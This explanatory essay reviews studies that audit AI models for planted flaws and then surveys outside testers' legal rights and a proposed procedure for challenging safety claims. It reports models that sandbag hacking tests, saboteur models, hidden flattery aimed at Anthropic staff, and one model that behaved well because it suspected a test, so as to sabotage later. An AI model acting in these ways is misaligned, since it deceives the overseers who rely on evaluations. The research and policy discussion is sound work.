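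People can play this auditing game only once, because afterwards they know what the flaw is. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) had AI agents attempt it repeatedly. A single agent succeeded 13 percent of the time and tended to get stuck on its first hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 percent. The researchers had developed the agents on this same game, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

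*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, included harmless models so that auditors couldn't do well by calling every model dangerous. Two models deliberately underperformed on some tests and three didn't, though some of the harmless ones had odd habits that looked suspicious. A team of three or four auditors had 160 person-hours to tell them apart.

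The auditors flagged all three harmless models. They missed one of the two underperformers, Cedar, and declared it "the only model that should be deployed". They flagged the other, Oak, but were most confident that it was holding back on a reasoning test, where it was doing its best, and less sure about the hacking test, where it was underperforming.

The auditors then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. If a model is hiding an ability, training it on a single correct answer may make its score jump. Training exposed Cedar and cleared one of the harmless models. But the auditors lost much of their suspicion of Oak, and they still flagged the other two harmless models. They finished with two right out of five, slightly worse than guessing. They ran out of time before they could train Oak on the hacking test, and later analysis suggests that doing so would have exposed it.

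Anthropic got a much better result in January 2026 with an easier problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work but not to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent ran about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A researcher who also works on Anthropic's real pre-release audits then read the agent's reports and some of the conversations, and identified all five models correctly within two hours.

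The agent's overall reports and scores singled out only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually noticed sabotage in individual conversations with the other two, but it lost this evidence when summarising thousands of conversations.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran the largest of these exercises, with 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. Their agent made 16 attempts to find each model's hidden behaviour with each set of tools. It succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts with chat alone and 58.0 percent with the best tool. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by 2026 standards, so a stronger agent would probably do better.

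However, the agent was told that every model had a planted behaviour, and it succeeded if any one of its ten guesses was right. A company that received ten accusations, nine of them wrong, would reasonably ask for better evidence.

| Exercise | Flaws found | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, human teams | 3 of 4 teams succeeded | None in the game |
| Bricken and colleagues, one agent | 13% of attempts | None in the game |
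| Bricken and colleagues, pooled agents | 42% of attempts | None in the game |
| Taylor and colleagues, without training | 1 of 2 models | 3 of 3 |
| Taylor and colleagues, with training | 1 of 2 models | 2 of 3 |
| Treutlein and colleagues, person and agent | 3 of 3 models | 0 of 2 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, chat only | 35.5% of attempts | None in the game |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | 58.0% of attempts | None in the game |

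### How much access helps

Auditors with black-box access can send a model messages and read its replies. Some interfaces also let them write the start of the model's answer or have the model continue raw text. If they have the weights (the numbers that make up the model), they can examine its internal activity or train it further. They can search the training data only if the developer shares it.

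Bricken and colleagues found that searching the training data and looking inside the model were key to winning Anthropic's 2025 game. The UK auditors' most effective method also relied on training access. In AuditBench, however, the three best tools were all black-box. The best used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow.

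These findings may be compatible. In AuditBench, looking inside a model helped mostly when the model had learned its behaviour from documents describing that behaviour, a training method borrowed from the 2025 game. It helped much less when the model had learned from example conversations. For the hardest group of models, agents succeeded in 22 percent of attempts on average, and no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points.

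Extra evidence sometimes made the agent worse at detecting flaws. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave it summaries from an automated testing tool, it detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17. But it detected a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 attempts, down from 60. It relied on the summaries and asked far fewer questions of its own. Another tool, meant to make models more honest, often led them to report faults they didn't have.

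Access is much less useful without time and practice. The UK auditors had permission to train all five models but never got around to training one of them.

### When a model recognises a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better during the test, as a forensic analyst might. One of Anthropic's saboteur models was asked to release an AI model without authorisation. It wrote in its reasoning that the request might be a test, and that refusing could earn it trust and so more freedom for sabotage later. It then refused. Anyone who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour, but the auditor could also read the reasoning.

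Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 100 real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves well in those. Its failure rate in testing will be about 1 in 1,000. More tests of the same type will only make evaluators more confident in the wrong figure.

Treutlein and colleagues didn't train their saboteurs to notice tests, and they list this as a gap for future work. The gap matters because a model that sabotaged real work but behaved well when audited could have passed their audits.

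The Houston laboratory made its fakes more convincing by using real materials, such as drugs the police were about to destroy. AI evaluators could similarly build tests from a company's real internal tasks, but an outsider would struggle to do this without help. The laboratory needed access to the police evidence system and permission to submit requests in officers' names. Likewise, a challenger would need the company to let planted tasks into its ordinary work.

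The auditors in these games also knew they were taking part in an exercise. A test closer to the Houston programme would put a flawed model into a company's normal queue of pre-release audits without telling the auditors.

### How many clean tests a claim needs

If a model fails in a fraction *p* of uses, the chance that it passes all *n* independent, randomly chosen tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5 percent. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*np*), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

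Evaluators need about 3,000 tests without a failure to support a claim that a model fails less than once in 1,000 uses. Kaur (2026) calculates the exact figure as 2,995 in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A single failure in 3,000 tests would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1 in 630.

Kaur compared eight widely used collections of safety tests, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. One of the best known, AdvBench, has 520. A model that fails once in 100 prompts would pass all 520 only 0.5 percent of the time, so a clean result is good evidence against failures that common. A model that fails once in 1,000 would pass 59 percent of the time. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean tests, and few evaluators could run that many if each test is a long task that a person must check.

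Test writers often produce many variants of one prompt, and a model that passes one variant will probably pass the others. Kaur's rough correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of variants in each family and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 variants per family and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 prompts count as about 880 independent ones.

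Anthropic's auditor caught all three saboteur models it was tested on, but an auditor that misses 63 percent of such models would still catch all three one time in 20. Showing that an auditor misses fewer than 1 in 100 would require testing it on about 300 flawed models without a miss.

### Why attacks are not random tests

The 3/*n* rule assumes that evaluators draw their tests at random from the situations in which people will use the model. An adversarial challenger looks for situations where the model will fail, and adjusts each attempt based on the last. If 10 of her 100 attempts succeed, ordinary users won't necessarily see a 10 percent failure rate, and if none succeed, she hasn't shown that the rate is below 3 percent. Kaur counts the challenger's whole campaign as a single trial, and someone else would have to repeat it from the beginning to produce a second.

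Random tests can miss a flaw that appears only with certain users. One of the behaviours in AuditBench was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everybody else normally. Three thousand questions from the general public might all get honest answers, and the 3/*n* bound would be correct for the public even though the test had missed the flaw. The agent rarely found this behaviour by chatting. With a tool that made the model write the user's messages, it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on two of the models, because those models kept writing messages from users who worked at Anthropic.

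A failed attack can be good evidence of safety, but how good depends on how often the same attackers succeed against other models. Suppose a team breaks 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine (90/10). If the team instead breaks 85 percent of acceptable models, the odds fall by a factor of only 1.5 (15/10). Kaur therefore objects to reporting an attack's success rate without saying how often it would succeed against an acceptable model.

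Estimating the first of these rates requires a model that the organisers know to be unsafe, which auditing games could provide. In the first stage of the UK study, the auditors cleared one of the two underperforming models and none of the three harmless ones, so their approval was, if anything, evidence that a model was underperforming. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that one team and a handful of models are far too few for a reliable estimate.

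These rates matter much less when a company says its model can never do something, because one clear example refutes that claim, however many attempts the challenger made. The same is true of Apollo's third claim.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Organisers usually plant a flaw by briefly giving the model extra training on one behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this changes a small, readable part of the model, which could make a planted flaw easier to find than one that emerged gradually during ordinary training. Organisers can only plant flaws they have thought of.

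Planting a flaw can also make it harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 models in which an earlier project had hidden a rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The original training had damaged the models' ability to hold a conversation. When asked to explain a decision, one model gave no reason because it had learned to answer only yes or no. Even if the flaw in a model like that isn't well hidden, an auditor might miss it because of the damage from training.

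Wang and colleagues retrained the models with the same hidden rules, using a method that did less damage. One tool for reading a model's internal activity tended to improve most at uncovering the rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most. In another set of 19 models, the tool's success had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on a test of general knowledge. These are correlations, and the other tools didn't all follow the same pattern, but how organisers plant a flaw clearly can affect how good an auditing tool looks.

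The UK game is probably better evidence about flaws that a developer plants to fool evaluators than about flaws that arise by accident. Taylor and colleagues think that a model that came to underperform without its developer intending it might be easier to catch if it reasons openly about its strategy, though it might also resist attempts to bring out its full ability.

The organisers' answers can also be incomplete, as they were with Houston's contaminated cocaine. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the faults their original model already had, so an agent could report a real problem and still get no credit. One of Anthropic's "harmless" models gave a clearly false report when asked to monitor another AI.

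Auditing agents sometimes find natural flaws. Bricken and colleagues' agents found unplanned behaviours in Claude 4 models, including a tendency Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" state. These discoveries can't give a miss rate, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in those models. Scores from planted flaws are better suited to comparing auditors on the same models. Even then, Sheshadri and colleagues recommend using models trained in many different ways, since nobody knows which most resemble the models that companies will build next.

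## What rights outside testers of AI have now

The auditors who searched for planted flaws got their models and tools from the people running the experiments. An uninvited tester usually starts with an ordinary customer account and whatever the company has published. As of December 2026, what she can do with them still depends largely on the company's own rules.

### Finding a claim to test

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, requires large developers to publish a report when they deploy a new model. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which start to take effect in January 2027. All three laws require the report to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

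A tester may therefore first see a claim on the day the model comes out, too late to test it before people start relying on it. Many claims are also hard to refute. Anthropic, for example, assessed the alignment risk from Claude Opus 4.7 as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". If a tester got the model to deceive her in 50 conversations, she still couldn't say she had disproved the claim, because "very low" doesn't specify how many would be too many. The institute recommends that Anthropic adopt numerical thresholds tied to specific risks.

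### What companies' terms allow

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) reviewed the policies of seven AI developers. It found that the terms of service for popular systems banned much of the testing that would reveal a safety flaw, including "jailbreaks" (prompts that get past a model's safeguards). Companies wrote these terms to deter criminals, but the terms also applied to researchers.

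Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They describe an artist who found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

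Most of this evidence comes from the experiences of the researchers and their colleagues, and companies may have changed their terms since. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. But a researcher can't know whether a company will be lenient, and she may need the same account for her other work.

An outside tester also has to consider lawsuits. In the United States, a company could sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a copyright law against bypassing technical locks. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

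In 2022 the Justice Department said it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the computer fraud law. The policy doesn't prevent companies from suing, and it may not cover AI safety testing. At a 2024 workshop, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that existing protections cover software security testing but need to be extended to testing for problems such as bias and harmful outputs (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024).

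A tester avoids most of these problems if she can download the model's weights and run it on her own computers, since nobody can suspend her account. This is one reason researchers did so much of their work on Meta's Llama models. But a flaw in a downloadable model doesn't show that a company's closed model has the same flaw.

### The proposed safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue anyone who tests in good faith and follows published rules. The second, a technical safe harbour, is to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise such testers' accounts, to let them appeal any penalty, and to restore their accounts if the appeal succeeds. In return, testers would report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

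The company also shouldn't have the only say on whether someone acted in good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic had reserved for themselves. Otherwise, a company could withdraw its protection from anyone whose findings it disliked.

One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that nobody would get immunity in advance, and that testers would have to show afterwards that they had followed the rules. This works quite well for lawsuits but less well for account suspensions, because a company that sees a customer asking how to grow a pathogen has to decide quickly whether to cut them off. To deal with this, they suggest that universities or nonprofits vet researchers, give them access, and take responsibility for any misuse. They admit that a company could still choose only a few partners or leave out the more critical ones.

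OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, though it left some doubt about what this covered. More than 350 researchers and advocates then signed an open letter supporting the idea. But in February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, written by several of the same people, found that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection.

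HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders for finding security flaws, offers a standard promise that companies can adopt (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Under its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a company agrees not to sue good-faith researchers and exempts them from any terms that would get in their way. That exemption should make it harder to justify suspending a researcher's account, but the statement doesn't mention suspensions or appeals. It also protects only research that the tester reports to the company, and doesn't oblige the company to reply.

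OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. OpenAI selects the testers in its network, some of whom work as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's disclosure policy limits researchers to what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. Measuring how often a safeguard fails can take thousands of tests, so this limit is a poor fit for that work, though it is sensible for a website flaw that one demonstration can prove.

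*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives a rough comparison of companies. It scores them on seven questions about what happens after a model's release, three of which concern safe harbours, bug bounties and policies for disclosing flaws. IBM got all seven points, OpenAI five, Anthropic four and Google three. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI got none. The index measures what companies disclose, so IBM's perfect score doesn't show how it would treat a tester who found something embarrassing.

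Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer could, without waiting for a law, publish on its website permission to test and a promise not to retaliate. They would protect testers from both lawsuits and suspensions, but would exclude anyone who stole or misused sensitive information.

### What bug bounties pay for

A bug bounty is a reward for reporting a flaw. The Future of Life Institute compared the programmes that companies were running up to early June 2026:

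| Company | What it rewards | Who can enter | Top reward | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Jailbreaks on harmful biological questions, and security flaws | Members of a private programme | $35,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI, for GPT-5.5 | Jailbreaks on biological questions | People it invites or whose applications it accepts | $25,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Google | Security flaws and abuse of its AI products | Almost anyone | $20,000 | The researcher chooses when, after giving notice |
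| Meta | Privacy and security flaws | Anyone | $30,000 | After Meta has had reasonable time to investigate |
| xAI | Conventional security flaws, but not model behaviour | Not stated | $20,000 | After xAI closes the report |

The institute found no public programme at Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai.

OpenAI promised its full $25,000 reward only to the first person whose single jailbreak worked on all five of its test questions. It said it might pay smaller amounts for partial success. If 50 equally skilled teams entered and one was certain to win, each would get an average of $500 from the main prize. That might attract people who enjoy the challenge, but it wouldn't pay for months of careful work.

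OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement covers every prompt, answer and finding. If nobody wins, outsiders can't tell how many people tried, how expert they were or how long they spent.

These programmes also reward people for breaking a product, not for showing that a safety argument is weak. The six people who reviewed DeepMind's safety case found serious gaps without attacking the model, and none of these bounties would have paid them for it.

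### Who can afford to test

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between deciding what to test and controlling the computers, models and money that a test needs. Kenya's AI Safety Institute took part in a 2025 international exercise on AI agents. Its staff wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili, but there is no record of them running the models. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing.

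Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects under the headings of power, access, adequacy and independence. People who designed an evaluation without controlling the resources behind it never had more than partial independence. This follows partly from the definition, because evaluators count as independent under the framework only if they can also run their tests, repeat them and sustain them.

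The distinction is still useful for judging offers of free model use. The framework classes a company's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the company can withdraw them after an unwelcome result. It classes a foundation grant as the evaluator's own while the funding lasts. But it leaves out legal protection, and a well-funded evaluator could still be sued.

### Reporting a flaw and getting a reply

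The same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, but a tester has to report it to each company separately. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filling in forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more. Their system, FLARE-AI, requires as few as six pieces of information and prepares a single report for all the developers, security bodies and incident databases concerned.

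They consulted Anthropic and Google, among other organisations. When FLARE-AI launched in July 2026, however, it was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. It could save testers a lot of time, but a company that receives a report can still ignore it.

In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) propose that every published evaluation come with a procedure for disputing it. The developer would link to a form, name the team responsible for answering, and publish its criteria and deadlines. If the team confirmed a problem, the developer would have to correct the evaluation or do more testing.

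This would be a real improvement and fairly cheap. But the team would belong to the developer, so a tester who thought its answer was wrong would have no one else to appeal to. The proposal is also less developed than the rest of the framework. The sample cards for two small models, OLMo 2 and Qwen3, have space for outside risk assessments but no instructions for disputing a result.

Bug bounty programs offer testers something close to a reply, but mostly for flaws other than safety problems. xAI usually sorts reports within about a day and resolves them within about three weeks, but it excludes safety problems. Google promises regular updates and a fix in a "sensible timeframe". The Future of Life Institute found no stated timeline at Anthropic or OpenAI.

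Outsiders can also try public pressure. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) covers 43 disputes, including lawsuits, complaints and protests. Some challengers won outright, such as the British students who forced the withdrawal of an algorithm that graded their A-levels. More often, success was partial or reversible. Institutions denied responsibility, kept their systems opaque, restricted the challenge, or made small concessions to gain time. The cases were mostly well documented and high-profile, so a lone tester with a technical complaint would probably do worse.

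### What the EU gives outsiders

The EU's AI Act lets some outsiders report concerns to a public authority, the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission selects a scientific panel of independent experts, who can send the Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or if they think it meets the conditions for the Act's stricter rules on systemic risk. The panel has to give its reasons. The Office may then investigate, but doesn't have to. A tester could send her findings to the panel, but the Act gives her no right to make the panel consider them.

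Companies that build products on somebody else's model have a more direct right, because they can complain to the AI Office that the model's developer has broken the Act. A firm that sells hospital software built on the model could use this route, but a university researcher with the same evidence couldn't. Anyone can complain to a national market surveillance authority, but the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

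The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself if the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code. This resembles what Corey Pickett won from the New Jersey court, except that the Office decides whether to use the power.

The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, adds duties towards outside evaluators. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. They must give the evaluators enough time, computing power and information, and adequate access, which may include a model's internal activity and versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories can't store or analyse the evaluators' tests without permission.

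These terms are better than many invited evaluators have negotiated. But a developer can skip the outside assessment if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The duty also benefits only evaluators the developer accepts.

### What US states give outsiders and staff

In June 2025, an expert group convened by California's governor published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). It supported both protection for whistleblowers and safe harbours for outside evaluators. SB 53, which became law that September, included the whistleblower protection but not the safe harbours.

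SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to act. If the company retaliates, they can sue and recover their legal fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The law doesn't list outside evaluators among the people they can tell, so it might do little for someone like OpenAI's three dismissed researchers, who were defending their work with outside organisations.

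A protected right to report is also less useful if staff have signed agreements to keep quiet. The Future of Life Institute judged that Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable as written but that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The EU's general whistleblower directive covers reports of AI Act violations.

Outsiders have much weaker rights. Under California's SB 53, members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, but a badly designed safety test doesn't count as one. Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under the law. The New York and Illinois laws expressly bar private lawsuits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

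Illinois is the first state to require outside audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The governor signed the law in July 2026, but none of it is in force yet. Whistleblower protection begins in January 2027 and the audits a year later, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The state will also create a way for the public to make reports, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats.

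The company will hire and pay its own auditor, but it can't tie the payment to the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor will see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law and any other material it reasonably needs. The company must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

This is stronger access than Second Sight had at the Post Office. However, the auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with its legal duties, including those concerning its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

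### The four parts of standing, regime by regime

| Regime | Notice | Access | Means | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company terms and safe harbours | Whatever the company publishes | An ordinary account, sometimes with a promise not to sue | None | None |
| Bug bounties | Rules on what counts as a flaw | An ordinary account or a place in the programme | A reward for successful attacks | The company accepts or rejects the report |
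| FLARE-AI | None | None | A quicker way to send reports | None |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Mostly for the AI Office and companies building on the model | For the AI Office, its experts, and evaluators the developer accepts | For those evaluators | The AI Office may act on an alert or a downstream complaint |
| California, and New York from January 2027 | Published reports | None | None | None |
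| Illinois, not yet in force | Published reports | For the company's auditor | The company pays its auditor | None |

The last column has the most empty cells. None of its entries gives an uninvited tester the right to demand a reasoned decision on whether a safety claim is wrong. The access and means entries for the EU and Illinois don't cover her either, because they apply only to people whom a company or the AI Office has chosen.

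## How a right to challenge an AI safety claim could work

In the United States, outsiders can get a ruling when they ask the patent office to cancel a patent or when they object to a nuclear reactor's licence, but uninvited testers of AI can't demand one. An AI procedure could borrow from both of these procedures, but it could also fail in the ways they have.

### What happened to patent and reactor challenges

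A company that thinks a competitor's patent is invalid can file a petition with the Patent Trial and Appeal Board. The board has about six months to decide whether to take the case. If it does, it normally has a year to rule. The board took more than two-thirds of petitions in 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Trends in IPR Institution Rates Under Director Squires* (2026).

That share then fell steeply, although Congress hadn't changed the law. In early 2025 the patent office's acting director took over decisions to refuse petitions for reasons other than their merits. One such reason was that a patent had been in force long enough to create "settled expectations." RPX's *PTAB Institution Rates Dropped in 2025 Amid Discretionary Denial Expansion* gives the acceptance rate as 68 percent in the first quarter of 2025 and 23 percent in the third.

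USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics* (2026) shows that the director refused 407 of 681 petitions at this discretionary stage between October 2025 and June 2026. At the next stage, which mostly concerns the merits, 314 of 416 petitions succeeded. Challengers filed only 395 petitions in those nine months, compared with 1,433 in the previous twelve (USPTO, *PTAB Trial Statistics*, 2025). Patent owners may deserve some protection from repeated challenges, but AI challengers would have little security if one official could refuse most of their objections without considering whether they were right.

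The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) hears objections from people whose interests a reactor may affect, but each objection must be specific. When the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey applied to renew its licence in 2005, a coalition of citizens' groups had 60 days to file its objections. It argued that the operator should take regular ultrasonic measurements at every level of a liner that might corrode. The licensing board agreed to consider this argument for only one region of the liner, according to *New Jersey Environmental Federation v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The NRC eventually renewed the licence.

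Over the past 20 years, the NRC has granted hearing requests in 60 percent of the proceedings where somebody filed one, according to its *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026). Fewer cases reach a hearing on the evidence. The NRC held such hearings for four of the eight combined licences it granted for large reactors. These figures don't show whether the hearings made any reactor safer.

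The NRC's predecessor adopted trial-like hearings partly because it expected them to resolve safety issues more completely and build public confidence. The NRC (1999) also cites a study that attributed the hearings to concern that an agency promoting nuclear power might regulate it too leniently. Outsiders have a similar reason to worry when an AI company assesses its own product.

Critics blame these objectors for long delays. A 2013 memo on the NRC's website quotes a 1981 article by Quirk and Terasawa, who found that reactors entering licensing in 1965 took an average of five years and nine months to begin commercial operation. Those entering in 1970 were predicted to take more than 12 years. They concluded that objectors lengthened licensing on average, but reactors and the rules for them were also changing, so the objectors' share of the delay is hard to determine.

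The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) attributes many of the longest delays to procedures that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) controls. For example, hearings on the evidence generally couldn't start until NRC staff had finished their review. The NRC (2026) acknowledged that its hearings had run well past the 12 to 18 months that a presidential order now allows for licensing decisions.

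Under a new NRC rule, hearings start as soon as practicable after the board accepts an objection. The target is to finish most cases in about a year and the simplest in about six months (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). Gayed writes in *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (2026) that the evidence stage should shrink from nine months or longer to about four. The rule took effect only in early December 2026, so nobody knows yet whether the boards can meet these targets.

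### A claim that somebody could refute

Suppose an AI company announces that its new model gives novices no significant help with a dangerous task. The company, its results and the procedure that follows are all invented.

The company gave 300 novices a harmless task that requires similar skills. Half could use only the web, and 15 of those 150 succeeded. The other half could also use the model, and 18 of those 150 succeeded.

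"No significant help" could mean that the model helped very little or that the trial was too small to tell. The procedure would therefore require the company to state an upper limit on how much the model helps. Suppose the company claims that the model raises novices' success rate by less than 10 percentage points, and the measured difference is 2 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −5 to +9. The result supports the claim because the whole interval is below 10.

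The company would also have to state the trial's error rates. If 10 percent of novices succeed without the model, a trial of this size would have about a 2.5 percent chance of wrongly clearing a model that added exactly 10 points, and about an 18 percent chance of failing to clear a model that gave no help.

Both figures assume that the trial resembles real misuse. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that developers should list and justify such assumptions for outside experts to review. Here, the company assumes that anyone who could do the dangerous task would also succeed at the harmless one, and that its novices got as much out of the model as a real attacker would. A challenger can dispute either assumption without disputing the arithmetic.

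Companies might publish vaguer claims to avoid challenges. The NRC proposed making objectors state whether an application omits something or contains something inadequate, and a panel reviewing AI safety claims could use the same distinction. A missing limit or error rate would then be enough grounds for an objection, and the panel could uphold it just by reading the document.

The company would also need to face a consequence for leaving the number out. Barnett and Thiergart would let regulators halt development if a company doesn't justify its assumptions. A milder rule would require the company to apply the safeguards it would need if its claim were false. Either rule would probably require a law, because under a voluntary scheme the company could stop making claims.

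### Days, people and money

The table uses the NRC's hourly cost estimates of $328 for challengers, $459 for companies and $158 for the people who decide. These rates are based on lawyers and nuclear engineers, and AI researchers may well cost more. A week means 40 hours for each person.

| Step | Days | People | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company publishes its claim, evidence, error rates and assumptions | 0 | 2 for a week | $37,000 | A guess, which leaves out the trial the company has already run |
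| Challenger files one objection | 30 | 2 for two weeks | $52,000 | The NRC's proposed deadline for its fastest cases, and a quarter of the work in the DeepMind review |
| Company answers, and the panel decides whether to order a test | 40 | 2 company staff for two weeks, 3 panel members for one | $92,000 | The NRC's proposed 20 days for an answer in its fastest cases and 20 for its quickest rulings. Staffing is a guess |
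| Challenger gets access and repeats the trial | 60 | 4 challengers and 1 company liaison for eight weeks, plus 300 novices | $867,000 | A guess, with $1,000 for each novice |
| Experts write a joint statement | 10 | 2 from each side for a week | $63,000 | A guess |
| Panel rules | 20 | 3 panel members for three weeks | $57,000 | A guess |
| Total | 160 | | About $1.2 million | |

The last three steps take 90 days, which is within the two to five months the NRC proposed for its own evidence stage. The total cost is about a third of the $3.8 million the NRC's figures imply for an average contested reactor case under the old rules. The $3.8 million is also a rough estimate, because the NRC has no data on what companies or objectors spend.

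The NRC estimates that objectors bear only about 15 percent of the total cost. The AI challenger would bear about 68 percent, mostly because she has to repeat the trial. Few people could afford this, so a fund would have to pay for the repeat trial once the panel accepts an objection. Developers could pay into the fund by a fixed formula, as long as they couldn't cut off a challenger whose results they disliked. If the panel rejects the objection, the case ends after 70 days and costs about $181,000.

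### Who files, and who decides whether to test

In this example, the challenger objects that the company gave its novices only four hours with the model and no training in how to use it. Someone planning an attack could practise for weeks. The panel would ask whether the objection is specific, whether it could change the conclusion, and whether a test could settle it.

The panel could have three members with legal and technical expertise between them, like an NRC licensing board. They should have to accept any objection that meets the written criteria and give reasons for any rejection, so that nobody could do what the patent office's director did. Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that people need an impartial second look with published timelines before they will accept an AI system's authority, even if the system performs well. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit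 to oversee AI auditors under government-approved standards, and this nonprofit could also run the panel.

A competitor might file an objection to delay a release or see the developer's secrets. Patent cases have a similar problem, since the challenger is often a company that the patent's owner is already suing. The patent office's director has restored strict rules on disclosing who is behind a petition, according to Fish & Richardson's *Post-Grant Report*. An AI panel could require the same disclosure and bar a competitor's staff from the access stage. It shouldn't reject an objection just because a rival filed it, since the rival may be right and has the expertise and motive to find a flaw.

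Private settlements are more worrying. Between 26 and 32 percent of patent cases settled in each fiscal year from 2022 to 2025. Settling may suit two companies arguing about money, but paying a challenger wouldn't make an AI model safer. The panel should be able to finish a case after the challenger withdraws.

The cost of legal formalities can also keep people out. The NRC proposed that organisations use a lawyer, because non-lawyers had often misunderstood its procedures. It expected this to raise objectors' average hourly cost from $296 to $328. For a dispute about a trial's design, a short form and some help from the panel's staff would probably work better.

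### Giving challengers access without spreading secrets

The challenger may need a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, so that refusals don't hide what it can do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that a malicious evaluator could use such a version to carry out an attack. Evaluators could also learn how to get past a company's safeguards, or carry knowledge from one company to another.

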